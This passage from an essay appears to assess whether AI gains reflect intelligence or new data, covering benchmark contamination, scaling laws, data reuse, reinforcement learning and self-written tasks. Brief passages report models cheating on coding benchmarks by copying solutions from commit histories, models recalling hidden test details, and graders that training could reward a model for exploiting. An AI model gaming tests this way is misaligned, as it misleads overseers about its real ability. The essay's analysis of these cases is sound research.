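OpenAI also found that models remembered some of the fixes. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Remembering a project's history is especially useful when the tests are unfair, because a model may recall a function name that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and the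 software version that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4% were broken, while experienced engineers found 34.1%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

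Some of the broken tasks make scores too high because their tests accept incomplete solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the earlier model had failed all of the broken 30% and the later one had passed them all, the score on the remaining tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72%. Copied or remembered solutions might account for some of that, but in its first audit OpenAI found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

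### Hidden, recent and unsolved questions

One defence against leaks is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It has access to 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, but Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five that OpenAI did not have. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that GPT-5 Pro depended on OpenAI's access. This is useful evidence for the argument because GPT-5 Pro belongs to the series that Kourabi and Patel traced to GPT-4o's base model. Secrecy is never perfect, since anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

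Questions that appear after training has ended avoid that problem. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models' accuracy on puzzles that people posted online at different dates. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 and 24 points. The drops may reflect leakage, or the newest puzzles may just be harder. The second explanation better fits Grok 4.7, which had the largest drop even though its stated cutoff is late enough to include the newest puzzles. The comparison between two OpenAI models is more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 15 points on the old puzzles and by 13 on puzzles newer than either model's stated cutoff, so it kept nearly all of its lead.

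A proof that nobody has found can't have leaked into a model's training data. AI companies have announced several solutions to open mathematical problems, but they seldom report their failures. OpenAI announced ten new results from Astra in August 2026 and acknowledged failed attempts on other problems, but didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

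*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, picking ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting and that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

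A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but doing so cost $405, which was over the budget. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought its total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at the other problems solved none of them.

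The over-budget result was on a problem that dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two, $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set, $N$, could never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are sets with

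$$N \le \varepsilon\, 2^n,$$

so the conjecture is false.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). This count includes work by anyone, with any amount of help or money, so it is not a benchmark score. Published solutions can enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff.

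Astra cannot have copied complete solutions to its five problems from its training data, because none existed. OpenAI may have trained it heavily on Lean proofs, but if so, the training led to new mathematics and not only to a higher score. The proofs may still combine known techniques in a way that people had missed. Adamczewski and Bloom expect experts to need time to judge how new the ideas are.

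The size of the gain is much harder to judge than its existence. Two problems solved against none is a small difference, although Astra's successes were repeatable. It solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. On problems this hard, a model that falls just short scores zero, so a modest improvement can look like a sudden new ability. Requiring a Lean proof can instead hide mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

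AI may also be improving faster at mathematics than in other fields, since computers can check many of the answers during training. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematical version of its capabilities index, but only 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. On the general index, Astra, the only model to solve any of the Erdős problems within the budget, leads its nearest competitor, Fable 5.1, by just 166 to 164. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 was 16 points.

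## How a model can learn more from the same text

Premise 4 is that a gain without new data must be a gain in intelligence. The cleanest way to test this is to compare two models trained on the same text, one much better than the other. Researchers routinely make such pairs by changing a model's size or training method while keeping the text fixed. These experiments show where the difference in performance comes from and how large it can get.

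### Separating the model's size from the amount of text

The curve that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss had no separate term for data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that has one. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss as

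$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. The second term is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The formula assumes the model is trained on each token only once.

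The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and increases the model from 100 billion weights to 1 trillion. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so compute rises tenfold while the text stays the same. The table shows the results for the original values and for a later re-estimate by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

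| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term, 100 billion weights | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| Size term, 1 trillion weights | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Data term, 10 trillion tokens | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| Lowest loss at any size | 1.78 | 1.85 |

With the original values, the larger model's loss is lower by 0.04. To get the same improvement without enlarging the model, the developer would have needed about 73 trillion tokens. A bigger model can therefore substitute for a lot of extra text. But the data term stays at 0.094 however large the model becomes, so the loss can't go below 1.78. All further increases in size combined would lower the loss by less than the first tenfold increase did.

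Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots on one of the original charts and refitted the formula. A member of Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The team had also rounded the exponents too coarsely. The new values make the data term at 10 trillion tokens much smaller, slightly less than the gain from the larger model, so they imply that no amount of extra text could match that gain. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the models in the experiments, so the exact figures are not reliable, but the formula has a floor with either set of values.

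Even a fall of 0.04 in the loss could matter, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model could become much better at the few tokens that decide whether a proof works while its average loss hardly changed. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as the earlier model Gopher and trained on more than four times as much text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla's loss on a sample of web pages was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but its average score on MMLU was more than 7 points higher. On MMLU's college mathematics questions, Chinchilla scored lower, at 32% against Gopher's 37%.

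Sometimes the model with the lower loss does worse on tasks. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained two models on the same 500 million tokens. The one with 2.2 billion weights had a lower perplexity than the one with 700 million (17.7 against 18.5), but it did worse on average across 19 language tasks. Loss is a poor guide to how much more a person could do with a model, though it is a good guide to whether pretraining is going well.

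### Repeating the text

The formula's floor is for a single pass over the text, and developers can make more than one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion weights, to find out what further passes are worth. One of the largest models made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made a single pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. They summarised the value of repetition as

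$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They estimated $R^{*}$ at about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text as one, and sixteen passes about 10.5 times. No number of passes could be worth more than 16 times.

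Another experiment used only 100 million tokens. Repeating the text and using a much larger model than usual for so little data cut the loss by more than half, so the usual single pass had left a lot in the text unlearned. The best results took about 7,000 times as much compute as that single pass.

But too much repetition does harm, which this formula doesn't allow for. The model overfits, which means that it learns the particular passages in its training text at the expense of patterns that also hold in new text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion weights and found that they could describe the harm quite well by adding one term to the loss,

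$$P \, R \, \frac{N}{U}$$

where $P$ is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of different text increases. A developer with a fixed text who keeps enlarging the model and adding passes will therefore make it worse in the end.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing models trained on it with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten passes for models with 300. The best number of passes over a fixed text fell with model size, from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.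 For a text of 500 million tokens, they predicted that the best model would have 164 million weights and make 5.3 passes, and that any compute beyond that would raise the loss.

### Better training on the same text

Chai and Xiong kept the training recipe the same throughout, but a different recipe can raise the limit considerably. One of the most useful changes is stronger weight decay, which continually pulls the model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

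In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, the lowest loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

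They then trained several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. This method, called ensembling, works partly because each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns. They estimated a limit of 3.17 for ever larger ensembles of ever larger models.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a smaller model can keep much of its benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new model on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new model, which was the same size as a single member of the ensemble, kept 83% of the improvement. An outsider would see only that a model of the same size, built from the same human writing, had become better.

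More methods followed in 2026. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training, so that the model had to predict the next token from less. *Slowrun* is a public contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, and *q0* (2026) compares entries with a standard reference model. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another language model rewrite each training document up to 32 times. They also tried joining the rewrites into one long document, and inserting explanations between parts of the original.

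| Method | Human-written text | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times |
| The same, five models averaged | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| The same, unlimited size and number of models | 200 million tokens | 5.2 times (extrapolated) |
| Hiding parts of the input (Xu and colleagues) | several sizes | 1.3 times |
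| Rewriting documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Joining the rewritten versions | 200 million tokens | 1.6 times |
| Inserting explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.8 times |
| Slowrun baseline (*q0*) | 100 million tokens | 10 times |

These figures have different starting points, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. The Slowrun figure is high partly because the reference model does very badly with only 100 million tokens, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Rewriting also doesn't strictly use the same text. The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had trained on far more than the experiment's 200 million tokens, and some of what it learned could have passed into the new documents. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that this doesn't fully explain the improvement.

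Scale is a bigger problem, because the worked example uses 10 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as 200 million. Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings, and their fitted curves predict that the savings will persist with more. That is encouraging, but 10 trillion tokens is still a long extrapolation.

In an experiment closer to commercial practice, they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the standard settings. The lower batch size and the repetition of the text accounted for much of the improvement, and the ensemble needs eight times the computation to answer. Even so, developers may be able to get a good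 deal more out of scarce specialist text than they have so far.

A developer can also change which parts of a stored collection a model is trained on, and how often. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only 13% of the available code from GitHub, so a successor could have used much more material without collecting new data. Removing bad pages can help too, though Muennighoff and colleagues found that it mainly helps with noisy collections. They got a bigger benefit from mixing in Python code, which helped up to as much as doubling the text would, even on tests of ordinary language. Other improvements don't change the text. Hoffmann and colleagues got lower losses from a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They also discuss mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so get the benefit of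 a larger model with less compute, although the advantage seemed to shrink at very large sizes.

### What this means for premise 4

In all these cases, the text already contained enough information for a better model, but the earlier training had not extracted it. The gain therefore comes from both the data and the method.

A defender of premise 4 could reply that learning more from the same evidence is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. This reply has some merit, but much of the improvement is in the training process, which engineers changed by choosing a larger model, more passes over the text or stronger weight decay. A model trained this way predicts better and may well reason better, but that doesn't show that it would need fewer examples to learn something new itself. Researchers would have to test that separately.

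This explanation could account for much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where pretraining seems to have produced most of the gain. It can't account for a gain between models built on the same base model, as the o1 and GPT-5 series may be, because they share the same main pretraining.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure better methods by the compute they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is four. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing weights and text in equal proportion, whereas earlier guidance had favoured larger models with relatively little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that this change gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 (2019) and 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM (2022).

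That improvement saved compute by using more text, whereas an ensemble saves text by using more compute. Both are progress in methods, but only the ensemble helps a developer whose supply of text has stopped growing. A single annual figure for such progress can obscure this difference.

Estimates of annual progress also differ widely. The 2024 study estimated about 3 times a year, meaning the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to about a third each year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has estimated 16 to 60 times.

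The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest is based on how well models predict text, so it mostly reflects improvements to pretraining. Estimates based on benchmark scores also count better post-training and any practice on the kinds of task in the tests. The compute needed to match last year's best model usually falls very quickly, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Surpassing every existing model with a given amount of compute is harder, so a high estimate of progress in matching models doesn't imply a high estimate of progress in surpassing them.

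None of the estimates cleanly separates new methods from new data. If a developer replaces poor web pages with better ones and the next model needs less compute, the reduction appears as algorithmic progress even though the training text has changed. An estimate of 3-fold or 30-fold progress a year therefore can't support the claim that models are improving without new data.

### How much text is left

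The supply of text matters for premise 5, that gains can continue without new data. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of public human writing are good enough for training, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained models on much more text than the compute-optimal amount. The estimate already allows for repeated passes over the same text, so repetition would not stretch the supply further.

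Such dates have moved before. An earlier version of the analysis, which Muennighoff and colleagues cite, projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. But the reason for concern is still that pretraining compute is growing much faster than web text, at about 300% a year compared with about 3%, according to Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper.

By a rough calculation, a training run of $10^{27}$ operations would use about 58 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the estimated stock, at the 20 tokens per weight that follow from Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate. A developer who used 200 tokens per weight, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, would need about 180 trillion, which is more than the low estimate of the stock. In specialist fields such as mathematics, and in most languages other than English, the shortage comes much earlier.

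Pretraining stopped growing for a while in 2025, probably not mainly for lack of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late that year, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to the cheaper gains available from training models to reason. In the article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of $10^{27}$ operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027. Scale alone was also not enough, since the article notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

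Another reply is that public writing is only part of the data that exists. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* points to private workplace documents and to the prompts, corrections and conversations that users produce every day. In reinforcement learning, models can also generate data by attempting problems. These sources are good reasons to doubt that progress will stop when developers have used up the public web, but they don't support premise 5, because they are all new data.

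### Whether such gains can continue

Without any of these new sources, better training on a fixed text could keep progress going for some time. If pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, and developers increase weights and text in equal proportion, the text they need doubles each year. A method that makes text go 5.2 times as far, which is Kim and colleagues' 2025 estimate for pretraining from scratch on 200 million tokens, would then cover about two years and four months of growth. Rewriting documents, which makes text go 1.5 times as far, would cover about seven months. These estimates assume that the savings hold at a scale nobody has tested in public, and that developers aren't already using the methods. If they are, current models already have some of the benefit.

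Each method's benefit is also limited. A developer can gain from finding the right weight decay only once, and each model added to an ensemble helps less than the last. Steady progress on fixed text would therefore need a steady supply of new methods. Researchers may find them, since people learn from far less text than any of these models. But a past jump in capability at an unchanged training cutoff is weak evidence that they will, because the jump may have come from a gain that was available only once.

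## Post-training as a source of new training data

Two models that share a base model differ mainly in their post-training, which uses its own data: practice tasks, the model's attempts at them, scores for those attempts, and text from other models. If this mostly undated material produced the gain, it is a mistake to attribute the gain to intelligence rather than data, as premise 4 does.

### One step of reinforcement learning

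Suppose a model in RLVR training makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program that compares its final answers with the known answer finds that two are correct. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the group's average is 0.25. The training software then works out how each attempt did compared with the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a common formula for this. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

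$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage. The standard deviation of two 1s and six 0s is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In the simplest version of the method, the software then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

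Here $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write that attempt. $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The step adjusts the weights to make the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, and each correct attempt counts three times as much as each wrong one.

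The training step applies to the whole attempt, so it also makes any pointless detour in a correct attempt more likely. Over thousands of problems this mostly averages out, because good methods appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, while detours don't.

Correct attempts get larger advantages when they are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

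The second formula looks a lot like ordinary training on examples. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the updates look like supervised learning, except that the model being trained wrote the examples. RLVR therefore resembles next-token training on text that didn't exist when pretraining ended, with a checker selecting the text the model should imitate.

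### How much one result can teach

The information in an RLVR step comes from three sources. The task designer decides what the model practises and what counts as success. The model's attempts supply the methods to choose between. Only the checker's verdicts show whether an attempt was right.

A verdict contains very little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, calculate that $k$ attempts at a problem provide at most $k$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the example, where an attempt has a 25% chance of success, each verdict provides 0.81 bits and all eight together provide about 6.5.

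The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model late in pretraining can learn about 3 bits from each token. A 500-word page of about 650 tokens then offers about 2,000 bits, or 300 times as much as the eight verdicts. Ord thinks 10,000 tokens is a reasonable guess for one attempt at a hard reasoning problem, so over eight attempts the model would write more than 100 pages to obtain its 6.5 bits. On tasks that take a person hours, he estimates that it would learn less than one bit per million tokens.

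A whole training run can involve little information. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the model's training at 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that is at most the information in about 2,700 pages.

A count of bits doesn't measure their value, so this is less of a problem than it looks for the idea that new data explain the gains. Ord himself notes that it is nearly always worth knowing whether a solution worked, while much of what a model learns from the web is the exact wording of somebody's hasty comment. Morris and colleagues also show that a very small change to a model can be useful. They applied reinforcement learning to a model with 7.6 billion weights but adjusted only 13 numbers. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose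 from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked examples raised it only to 83%.

Some of that gain may just come from the model learning to present its answers properly, since the paper also reports a score of 88% for the untrained model under a different set-up. Changing 13 numbers also can't have taught the model much mathematics, but it could well have drawn out ability that the base model already had, which would be a different objection to premise 4.

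The count of bits also leaves out the designer's choice of tasks. Two training runs with a million verdicts each have the same upper limit on bits, but if one uses geometry problems and the other uses spreadsheet work, the models will learn different skills. That difference comes from the tasks, which somebody had to make.

### What developers add

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. They distinguish between an environment, the setting a model can act in, and a task, an instruction with a grader to score the result. An environment might be a copy of a travel site, a spreadsheet program or a software project. On the travel site, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates.

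Most of the people who mentioned prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though a very complex programming task can cost $20,000. A faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

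Using the tasks is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of 64 attempts at a task, with 500,000 tokens for each attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

A task used five times over its lifetime would consume $2,400 of compute. The estimate isn't neutral, because Mechanize sells tasks and wants to show that expensive ones are worth buying, but it suggests why a developer would pay for good tasks.

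Good tasks are hard to make. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, so a stronger model needs new, harder tasks. The grader also has to be hard to cheat. For instance, a model may find the finished solution to a programming task in the project's later versions, and training would then reward it for looking there.

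Developers also buy questions and worked answers from doctors, scientists and other experts. When no program can check an answer, another model may grade it against an expert's list of requirements.

Another source is text from a stronger model. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an online essay, describes companies training large models that they never release and using them to write training text for smaller, cheaper ones. It says developers can keep such text accurate by giving the writing model a reliable document to work from or by discarding answers that fail a check. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese mathematics model, assembled up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of it synthetic.

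The essay also claims that language models show no notable signs of generalising beyond their data, which is too strong, given that GPT-6 Astra has proved new results. But the more modest claim, that developers find a weakness and then collect or generate data to fix it, matches what Barber and Denain's interviewees describe. It is a plausible alternative to premise 4 for most gains in mathematics, programming and office work, the fields where developers have bought the most tasks.

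### Tasks that models write for themselves

A defender of the argument could reply that models will soon write their own tasks, so progress will no longer depend on new data from people. The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games, but AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules.

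In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models. One model both invents tasks and solves them. Each task is based on a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The Python interpreter first runs each proposed program to establish the right answer and to remove programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice.

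The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. Training therefore favours tasks that are hard but possible, and these tasks get harder as the model improves.

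Zhao and colleagues took a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had specialised in programming and trained it on tasks it wrote itself. Its average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the tasks it wrote were all about code. Among comparable models trained on human-chosen problems, the best scored 48.6 overall after training on 57,000 problems.

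The model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human text, despite the "Zero Data" in the paper's title, and this made a large difference to the results. Versions of the model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, gained only 3.2. Thinking Machines avoided the Qwen models in some of its experiments because their pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Some of the 15-point gain in mathematics may come from the pretraining data.

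Several groups have since applied the idea to other kinds of task. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares some of these systems, including R-Zero, Agent0 and SPICE. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to search for information, using questions the model writes itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) and *SWE-growth* (2026) have models insert bugs into software and then repair them. All of these systems start from a pretrained model, and most also use some other outside input.

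| System | What the model writes | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Short programs and inputs | A Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | Agreement among its own answers |
| Agent0 | Questions that call for tools | Tools, and a majority vote among its own answers |
| SPICE | Questions and reference answers | A collection of documents |
| *Dr. Zero* | Questions to research | A search system |
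| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs | Real software projects |
| *SWE-growth* | Bugs | Real projects, developers' past fixes and a fixed teacher model |

The systems that rely on agreement are the closest to learning with no outside help, but a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that once a model has settled on a false consensus, it can earn more reward on bad tasks than on good ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous questions. Removing the filter that decides which tasks enter training led to irreversible collapse under every reward the researchers tried. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that self-written tasks also drift towards what the model already knows, and counters this by adding a small number of human examples.

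Both problems were smaller for AlphaZero. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game correctly, and playing a stronger opponent keeps producing new positions. Programming and formal mathematics have checkers that are nearly as good, so models may be able to improve in those fields for a long time without new human tasks. No comparable checker exists for business plans or history essays. Self-written tasks therefore give premise 5 some support in a few fields, though even there the interpreter or proof checker supplies information the model didn't have.

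### How much compute goes into post-training

Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data and notes that the saving depends on the benchmark.

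Post-training then grew very quickly because it had started so small. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and say that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth in post-training compute every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of the pretraining budget would overtake pretraining after eight months, and each further increase would then take about as much compute as enlarging the whole training run. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't last much more than another year.

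This complicates the argument about the cutoff. A tenfold saving in pretraining is a big improvement that required no newer text. But it came when developers began using a method they had barely used before, and they can only do that once.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord has also used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much further this can go. For o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On these charts, reinforcement learning compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

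Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching the benefit of one such step would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and so about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord thinks developers had already made an increase of about that size by October 2025, while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half of that total, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

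Ord also argues that most of the benefit came from longer reasoning. In one comparison, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much before answering as the base model did, and this contributed much more than the improvement at equal length. If so, the company has to pay for much of the gain again every time someone uses the model. Ord describes this as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. But most people wouldn't prove a hard theorem even if they had 30 times as long. A model also has to be able to use the extra time, and training made the longer reasoning useful.

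Ord's figures are difficult to reconcile with Epoch AI's. If scaling up pretraining 100-fold helps as much as scaling up reinforcement learning a million-fold, then tripling pretraining should help as much as scaling up reinforcement learning about 27-fold. Epoch AI says that when the reasoning methods appeared, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI credits post-training with the benefits of longer reasoning, which Ord counts separately. Ord's factor of a million could also easily be wrong by a large amount, because he multiplies several rough ratios together, some of them from charts of a single contest with no numbers on the compute axis.

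Khatri and colleagues provide better measurements, though on smaller models. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve,

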